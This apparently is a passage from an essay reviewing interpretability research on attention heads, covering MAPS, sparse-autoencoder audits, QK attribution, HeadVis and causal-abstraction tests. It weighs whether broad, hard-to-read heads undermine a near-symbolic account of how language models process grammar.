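A tool called MAPS avoids attention patterns altogether. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, use only a head's OV circuit. They compute

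$$M=E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

where *E* holds the vector that the model assigns to each token at the start, and *U* turns final vectors into scores for each token. The entry of *M* in row *s* and column *t* estimates how strongly the head promotes token *t* when it attends to token *s*. If the row for "France" has one of its highest scores at "Paris", the row for "Egypt" at "Cairo", and so on, the head maps countries to their capitals.

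Elhelo and Geva scored the heads of six models for 20 such relations. To test whether the models use the heads that scored highest for a relation, they removed those heads (up to 150 in Pythia 12B) and compared the effect with that of removing random heads.

| Relation | Accuracy, all heads | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, before → after removing the relation's heads |
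| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 89% → 90% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% | 92% → 63% |
| Word to first letter | 91% | 34% | 87% | 91% → 74% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% | 95% → 88% |

Removing the heads for capitals harmed almost nothing except that task, but the heads for comparatives also mattered for other tasks. MAPS identified 25 heads in GPT-2 small that copy names or do something similar and that earlier studies of the model had not recognised. So some heads had no known function only because nobody had examined them in the right way.

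A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads could do, so Elhelo and Geva also searched for patterns they had not chosen in advance. For each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens whose vectors the OV circuit enlarged most and listed the five tokens that the head promoted most for each. They then asked GPT-4o whether the list had a pattern. One head, for example, mapped periods of time to longer ones, such as "day" to "month" and "year" to "decade".

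GPT-4o found a pattern in 62% of the heads. The share ranged from 60% to 96% across the middle and upper layers, but only from 20% to 60% across the early and last layers. These figures are approximate, because human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern in only 80% of the cases they checked.

Broad heads are also most common in the early layers, at least in BERT and in the few left-to-right models that researchers have measured. This overlap doesn't show that broad heads are the unreadable ones, because Elhelo and Geva did not measure how widely each head attends, and the last layers had low rates too.

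They suggest that early heads compute general-purpose features for later layers, and that these features need not correspond to any word. The head that tracks nesting depth in Gao and colleagues' Python model would be an example, since no pair of tokens expresses depth. MAPS might find nothing in such a head even though its function is clear.

MAPS has an advantage for a broad head whose content corresponds to words, because it would work just as well if the attention weights were perfectly even. If the rows for "rain", "cloud" and "wind" all promoted weather words, an even average over a text about the weather would promote those words too.

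### The audit of GPT-2 small

Boleda's figure of about 90% polysemantic heads comes from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), who manually audited all 144 heads in GPT-2 small for *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on the combined outputs of the layer's 12 heads. Each resulting feature is a vector with one slice per head, and the norm of a slice indicates how much that head contributes. For each head, they inspected the ten features it contributed to most.

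In 14 heads, all ten features were related. In another eight, all but one or two were, and four heads had features of two kinds. Kissane and colleagues estimate that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles, so Boleda cites the audit correctly.

He and colleagues misdescribe the audit when they write that it "reports failed interpretation attempts" for more than 90% of heads, which they use as evidence for attention superposition. The audit briefly describes every head, and 60% to 97% of the sampled features were interpretable, depending on the layer. A polysemantic head in this sense has several roles that people can describe, at least in part.

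They confirmed two roles of head 10.2 by removing each head in its layer in turn. Removing 10.2 did clearly more harm than removing the others, both when the model had to repeat a number and when it had to complete a web address.

The 90% figure is a rough estimate, because ten features per head is a small sample and the length of a slice is an imperfect measure of a head's contribution. A head with ten related features could also have other roles that the sample missed, which would make the true share higher.

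The share also depends on how finely one divides roles. In head 5.10, all ten features tracked the kind of text the model was reading. The auditors counted the head as polysemantic because some of the kinds of text were unrelated, but they noted that it could equally have a single role, tracking context. A broad head that records the topic would probably have separate features for cars, pets and medicine, so this audit would count it as polysemantic even if it always did the same thing.

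Kissane and colleagues found features that track context, such as one that responds to texts about pets, in all the models they studied. Even in the first layer of GPT-2 small, six of the ten features of one head tracked context, including one for texts about cars. An autoencoder trained on the output of a head that attends to many words can reveal such features, which an attention map of the head would not show.

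The first layer was among the easiest to read by this method. Of 30 sampled features, 97% were interpretable, and replacing the layer's attention output with the autoencoder's reconstruction preserved 99% of that output's benefit for predicting text. But most features in the early layers responded to single words or pairs of words, so broad heads may contribute little to their readability. The result still supports the view that MAPS has low rates in early layers partly because it describes everything in terms of the vocabulary.

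In later layers of GPT-2 small, the reconstruction preserved between 76% and 90% of the benefit, so the features did not capture everything the heads do. *Copy Suppression* studies head 10.7 of the same model, whose main role is to make a word less likely when earlier layers predict it and it has already occurred in the text. This account explains 76.9% of the head's impact, so even careful work on a single head leaves some of it unexplained. Earlier studies had looked at the head on narrow tasks, where it appeared to favour wrong answers for no good reason.

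### Splitting an attention score into features

None of these methods explains why a head attends to one word and not another. For that, researchers can divide a score into contributions from pairs of features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call this QK attribution. They first use a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, where *a<sub>if</sub>* is the activity of feature *f* at position *i* and *d<sub>f</sub>* is its direction. Because the score multiplies the vectors of the two positions, it becomes a sum over pairs:

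$$\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_f\sum_g a_{if}\,a_{jg}\;d_f\,W_{QK}\,d_g^{\top}+\text{remainder}$$

An autoencoder's features let researchers write an attention score as a sum of terms plus a remainder. Each term pairs one feature at the position that attends with one feature at the position it attends to, and the largest terms suggest why the score is high. The remainder covers biases and whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

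Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". In the heads that fetched the name, part of the attention score came from a feature at "Sally" for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the heads' keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted other typical names for aunts, which shows that it uses the information.

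They had to change 3–10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads. They suspect that without freezing, later heads make up for the loss, as the backup heads in GPT-2 do.

QK attribution also revealed unexpected functions. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others did so when they clashed. The model did not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare. Injecting "red" in place of "yellow" at the attending position shifted attention between these heads and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

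### Three heads inspected with HeadVis

Luger and colleagues' tool HeadVis combines QK attribution with attention maps from many texts. They used it to examine heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and three of their cases show different ways a head can be unclear.

One early head was already known to help track the length of a line by attending from one line break to an earlier one. It also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, such as from "ability" to "interpret", and from the last three digits of a year to the "1" in front, as in "1776". When the researchers plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs in a few dimensions, the three kinds of attention formed separate clusters. The head is polysemantic but quite readable, since most examples fit one of the three functions. Even so, the researchers found that its attention within years is strong only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that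 neither the attention maps nor the feature pairs had shown.

Another head was first noticed because it picks the right option in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts on which it was most active and found no multiple-choice questions among them. The attention maps gave only a vague impression of what it was doing, and its queries, keys and outputs formed a continuous cloud without clusters.

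QK attribution suggested a common template in which the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant, such as a correct answer or the sentiment of a review, when the model is about to produce matching content, and then copies it. Features for different kinds of relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one very abstract function, but they cannot state it precisely enough to test it on new texts.

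In the third case, a middle-layer head attends between places, people and teams in ways that at first made little sense. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one city did not. In 98% of them, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own. The QK circuit explains why. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, that average falls to −0.47, while the average for cities elsewhere stays near zero. The head therefore attends less to the country's own cities, which leaves more attention for the foreign one.

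This pattern was hard to find in ordinary texts. In a story about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The top pair in the QK attribution was a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" and a feature for Zambia at "a". An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, and written the Zambia feature at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the names of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

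A head can therefore look meaningless on an attention map because it responds to features that earlier heads have placed on unimportant words. The same could be true of broad heads in the middle and upper layers, but not of BERT's head 1-1, which is in the first layer and has no earlier heads before it.

Luger and colleagues did not choose any of these heads for breadth, and their tool favours sharp attention. It groups examples by their largest attention weight, and its plots use the token pairs between which the head moves most. A head that never gives a token more than a few percent of its weight would rarely stand out in the groups or the plots.

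### Competition among many keys

QK attribution is also limited, particularly for broad heads, because it explains a single score, while the attention weight depends on how that score compares with all the others. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this. They can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend elsewhere.

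Take a head that attends to tokens of type A if there are any, and otherwise to tokens of type B. It needs only a score of 10 for A, 5 for B and 0 for everything else. In a text of 128 tokens, with at most one token of each type, the weights are as follows:

| Tokens in the text | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on each other token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.00004 |
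| B but not A | – | 0.54 | 0.004 |
| Neither | – | – | 0.008 |

B scores 5 in both of the first two rows, so its QK attribution is the same, although its weight differs by a factor of about 80. When neither type is present, every score is zero, so the head attends evenly and the attributions for that text don't show which types the head responds to. Luger and colleagues ask how often heads use such rules, and note that their analysis of single pairs would miss them.

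Large terms can also be irrelevant. Suppose a head gives four tokens scores of 5.2, 5.1, 5.0 and 5.1, and one feature of the attending word contributes 5 to each score, whatever the other word is. QK attribution would rank this contribution first for every token. But it cancels in the softmax, and the weights are 0.28, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.25. The slight preferences come entirely from the small terms. For a broad head, it would be more informative to first subtract each term's average over all tokens, then look for kinds of words whose terms are consistently above or below zero.

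Franco and colleagues look for the features a head responds to by breaking its QK matrix into pairs of directions, called singular vectors, ordered by how strongly they affect the scores. In a small model they trained, a head learned to attend whenever one feature was present at the attending position and another at the attended one. The strongest pair of singular vectors lined up with these two features. They proved that this should happen under fairly general conditions, and found indirect signs of it in GPT-2 and Pythia. This approach has a similar limitation, because the proof assumes that the head attends to particular pairs of features. If a head attends evenly because its QK matrix is close to zero, there are no such pairs to find.

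Reading the output avoids the problem of competition. With the attention weights held fixed, Kissane and colleagues can split a feature's activity into a sum of contributions from each token. Suppose a feature for texts about pets has an activity of 2, with 40 words contributing 0.05 each. No single word stands out, but if most of them concern animals, the source of the activity is clear. This would work even for a head with perfectly even attention. However, Kissane and colleagues did not sort their features by how widely the contributing heads attend, so we don't know how many of the readable context features come from broad heads.

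## Do broad heads count against the near-symbolic reading?

Boleda gets from broad heads to distributed processing in one sentence. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Some heads are broad and have no clear interpretation.
2. These heads do work that the model needs.
3. That work concerns properties of language.
4. The work is distributed in a sense that excludes symbolic processing.

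She concludes only that language models process some properties of language in a distributed way and others near-symbolically. A critic might go further and conclude that the near-symbolic reading fails. Whether that follows depends on how strong a claim the reading is.

| Version of the near-symbolic claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| Existence: some small parts of a model each handle a single linguistic construct | Every reported example turns out to be a mistake |
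| Grammar: such parts handle a substantial share of grammar | They turn out to contribute little to how models handle grammar |
| Rules: such parts apply rules whose variables any word of the right category can fill | Their behaviour depends on particular words, or on how common a combination is |
| Everything: models process all of language symbolically | One clear case of distributed processing |

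Boleda defends the existence and grammar versions and offers only tentative evidence about rules. She rejects the version in which models process everything symbolically, because she thinks language itself is partly fuzzy. Even if all four premises were true, broad heads by themselves could refute only this last version.

### How well the premises hold up

BERT's head 1-1 is very probably broad, but "no clear interpretation" means only that researchers don't know what the head does. The head that Luger and colleagues saw attending from "Ivory" to "a" also looked meaningless at first.

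The first draft of Boleda's paper counted processing as near-discrete only if a small sub-unit handled a piece of linguistic information "in an interpretable fashion". By that definition, a head that nobody could ever interpret would not qualify. The published definition drops the phrase, so a missing interpretation no longer rules out a head by itself.

Experiments that removed or changed broad heads suggest that models need some broad attention but not any particular broad head. BERT may need an average from head 1-1, but it hardly needs that head's own attention pattern. "Need" here can only mean that a model relies on broad heads as already trained, because GPT-2 can learn to predict short texts with hardly any broad attention.

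There is less evidence that the work broad heads do concerns language. The best-understood ones count either brackets in code or records hidden in a text. Topic is a better candidate for linguistic information, because it affects which words and constructions come next, and a broad average can carry it. But nobody has traced a particular topic or grammatical property through head 1-1 to BERT's predictions.

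A head with broad attention isn't necessarily non-symbolic. It can attend evenly to every bracket and still count them exactly, and a focused head can have several unrelated functions. The non-symbolic reading is more plausible for a head that averages many weak hints about the topic, because it produces a graded quantity, with no sharp line between a text about the weather and one about farming. But a later layer may turn that quantity into a yes-or-no decision, so we can't tell from the broad head alone how the model treats the topic.

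Broad heads therefore give only weak support even to the modest conclusion, but Boleda's case for a synthesis would be about as strong without them. She points out that the top 20 models on a standard leaderboard all correlate at 0.91 or more with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, close to the human figure of 0.93. This is evidence about behaviour, and a model could in principle produce graded ratings from discrete parts. For evidence about the inside of models, she cites Durrani and colleagues, who found far more neurons responding to the part of speech of content words, such as nouns and verbs, than to that of function words, such as determiners.

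### Are the focused heads typical?

A better case for the strong conclusion rests on how the focused heads were found. Clark and colleagues tested all 144 heads on each grammatical relation and reported the best one. This is a good way to find specialised heads, but it doesn't show how much of BERT's handling of grammar depends on them. If 14 of the 144 heads each handled one relation, they might account for 80% of what attention contributes to grammatical predictions, or for 5%, and their attention maps could look the same in both cases.

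Boleda acknowledges the problem, calling for methods that go beyond "specific, cherry-picked phenomena" and noting that the vast majority of the findings concern English. The objection doesn't weaken the claim that some near-symbolic processing exists, because an example can be real without being typical. But it could weaken the claim that such processing covers a substantial share of grammar.

The share probably varies a lot between constructions. In BERT, much of the grammatical information in attention lies outside any one head. But in the left-to-right models that Kumon and Yanaka studied, a few heads accounted for much of the effect in sentences with a displaced "who". Neither result gives a figure for grammar as a whole.

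Researchers can also misdescribe a head if they study it on a narrow task, as they did at first with head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. A head that looks dedicated to one construct may therefore have a more general function.

Boleda cites a study by Merullo and colleagues, which found that some components of the circuit that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary" also help GPT-2 name the colour of an object described earlier in the text. She takes this reuse as a sign of abstraction, which is reasonable because symbolic systems apply the same operations to different material. But on the strict reading of her definition, a head that helps with both tasks does not serve "a single linguistic construct". More general components fit the classical idea of a symbolic operation better but fit the strict reading worse. Another of her examples, a circuit in the model Gemma 2B, avoids this conflict because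 it handles one construct, subject–verb agreement, in both English and Spanish.

One reply from defenders of the near-symbolic reading is that broad heads do not refute an existence claim. If one small part of a model handles a single construct, it does so however many broad heads the model also has. This reply would be weak if a large network could be expected to contain a few such parts by accident. But Boleda also cites Gurnee and colleagues, who found some of the same grammatical neurons in several separately trained copies of a model. Accidents would not recur like this, so something about language data or training seems to make such neurons more likely.

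The other reply is that near-discrete parts occur where language is most regular. If so, the synthesis would predict the distribution of focused and broad heads. As Boleda observes, the evidence comes overwhelmingly from areas such as grammar, where symbolic formalisms have been most successful. But researchers have mostly looked in those areas. To search for a possessive head, they need texts with the possessives labelled, and linguists can supply such labels most easily where the categories are clear.

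Comparisons within one study are more informative, because the method stays the same. Their results are mixed:

- Kumon and Yanaka found shared heads for constructions with "who" but not for words like "any" and "ever", whose use depends partly on meaning. This is what the reply predicts.
- The difference that Durrani and colleagues found between function words and content words also fits. But there are few function words in a language, and a short list may simply need fewer neurons.
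- In an older translation model, Bau and colleagues found that gender and number were more distributed than tense. This fits badly, because agreement in gender and number is one of Boleda's own examples of regularity.

Regularity may well encourage near-discrete processing, then, but it is not a reliable guide to where such processing occurs.

### Are the regularities rules at all?

Some linguists would object that the focused heads have been misunderstood. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, argue that people do not produce or understand language by applying symbolic rules. They use "rule" to mean an abstract pattern with variables that any member of a broad category can fill, regardless of its meaning or frequency. In their view, speakers instead know hundreds of thousands of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a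 function. Constructions often contain open slots, but the slots restrict what can fill them.

One of their examples is "X is the new Y". The pattern is productive, since people easily make new sentences with it, such as "Semiconductor chips are the new oil". But "103 is the new 101" makes little sense, although "50 is the new 40" is fine and all four are numbers. Similarly, "She told them something" is natural but "She proclaimed them something" is not, although both verbs describe speaking. Other researchers had argued that anyone who learns a new verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Weissweiler and colleagues reply that "think twice" means to hesitate, and that "work twice" makes people expect "as hard".

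They also cite evidence from training. Computer code follows strict rules, and adding it to a model's training data improves the model's performance on logic and mathematics. But one study found that adding code hurt performance on some language tasks, including one about the English passive. If ordinary grammar worked like code, one would expect performance on those tasks to improve too.

If Weissweiler and colleagues are right, BERT's possessive head may be tracking a very common construction instead of applying a rule about possessives. That would undermine the rules version of the near-symbolic claim but not the existence version, because a small part of a network that handled only "X is the new Y" would still satisfy Boleda's definition. Boleda cites their paper for the view that the exceptions make regularities "an epiphenomenon at best". But they allow rule-like constructions "as a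 limiting case", so their position is closer to hers than the citation suggests.

Their argument is about how people and models use language and includes no evidence about attention heads. Many of their examples, such as "green tea", which is more yellow than green, concern word meaning, where Boleda agrees that symbolic treatments fail. The two sides disagree about core grammar, where an experiment could help. A head that applied a rule about possessives should link "its" to the right noun equally well whether the noun is common or rare, and whether the combination is ordinary ("its plant") or odd ("its Tuesday"). A head that tracked a construction should do worse with unusual combinations. The overall accuracy that Clark and colleagues report does not separate these cases.

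Existing results suggest that language models form partly abstract variables. The variables that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B were not perfectly abstract, and Li and Webb's small models hardly formed abstract variables when each training word always played the same role. Words in ordinary text can play more than one role but not every role, so training on it could plausibly produce partly abstract variables.

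### Can a symbolic reading fit any network?

A near-symbolic reading that no evidence could refute would be no better than a refuted one. Defenders could make the reading irrefutable by supposing that every broad head runs a symbolic program in an encoding nobody has deciphered. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives a strong reason not to accept this answer.

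They examine a common test of whether a network runs a particular algorithm. Researchers first train an alignment map, an invertible function that translates the network's hidden state into a list of numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. They then run the network on two inputs, copy those numbers from one run into the other, and translate the result back into a hidden state. The test succeeds if the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same substitution.

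For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If researchers replace its value with the value from a text where the first person is the giver, the answer should change to "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every network passes this test for every algorithm that solves the same task. The proof's main conditions are that each layer's hidden states still distinguish all the inputs and that, for every possible answer, each layer has a hidden state that leads to it. Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variables, and select a hidden state that produces the required answer. The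 researchers are then crediting the network with a computation that the map performs.

This also happens in practice. The language model Pythia-410M began to solve the task with the two names after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map passed the test almost perfectly at every stage, even when the model's weights were still random.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect this result with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. If nothing limits how a physical system's states correspond to a program's steps, one can describe almost any system as running almost any program. Geiger and his co-authors are willing to say that such a system implements the program in a minimal sense, but they deny that this explains much, because a good explanation should also predict what the system does with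 new inputs.

One of their examples makes the difference clear. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. Now take a circuit that checks the first pair and, separately, computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step. It never checks the second pair by itself, but an observer can work out that result from the other two:

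| First pair matches | Final answer (pairs alike) | Are these two values equal? | Second pair matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

The last two columns always agree, so a suitable map can find the obvious algorithm in this circuit. But if the second pair consists of unfamiliar objects, such as arrows, a system that actually checks each pair only has to learn when two arrows match. This circuit would have to learn the whole answer again for every combination of a familiar pair with arrows.

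### What keeps the reading testable

The simplest restriction is to allow only linear alignment maps, which can rotate or stretch the space of hidden states but cannot compute much. In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, the success of linear maps followed Pythia's accuracy during training much more closely than the success of flexible maps did. Allowing no map at all, and accepting only single neurons or heads, would exclude too much. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network trained on the task with two pairs in which no sets of neurons matched the algorithm's variables, but a rotation revealed them.

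Linear maps are not completely safe either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used one to make Pythia-1B appear to choose between "is" and "are" by the subject's gender, with "is" for "the man" and "are" for "the woman", which no competent model of English does.

A small example shows how such an illusion can arise. Suppose a hidden state contains two numbers, *g* for gender (−1 masculine, 1 feminine) and *n* for grammatical number (negative for singular, positive for plural), and the model uses only *n* to choose the verb. A linear map can convert these to *g* and the difference *d* = *n* − *g* without losing information. For "the man", both *g* and *n* are −1, so *d* is 0. If researchers replace *g* with the 1 from "the woman", keep *d* at 0 and convert back, they get *n* = *d* + *g* = 1. Changing the gender therefore makes the verb plural, even though the model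 doesn't use gender to choose it.

The same thing can happen with an algorithm that researchers take seriously. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods included the hypothesis that models store this carried digit as a variable. Sutter and colleagues found a linear map that seemed to locate it in Llama-3.1-8B. But when they removed the two dimensions involved, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, though they acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated. Another reason for caution is that, in the hidden states, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer, whereas for genuine subject-verb agreement the two could be aligned.

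Another check is to test the flexible map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed for Pythia-410M with random weights but still worked perfectly for the trained model. So even a flexible map can be informative if it has to work on words that weren't in its training data.

These results suggest that researchers should fix the type of map in advance, keep it as simple as they can, and test it on words they did not use to fit it. They should also confirm that the same procedure fails on an untrained network, and that removing the part they identified harms the model's handling of the construct, after allowing for backup heads.

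Much of the evidence for specialised heads involves no learned map, so the triviality objection doesn't apply to it. Clark and colleagues read off the largest attention weight, and Yang and colleagues copied a head's whole output from one prompt to another. But McCoy and colleagues fitted a map to find constituents in hidden states, so these checks matter more for their results.

The standard also applies to broad heads. The evenly attending head in Gao and colleagues' Python model does well on it, because the head's function is easy to describe and they used the description to predict the model's mistakes. That example comes from computer code, and nobody seems to have used a broad head in a language model to make a similar prediction about ordinary sentences.
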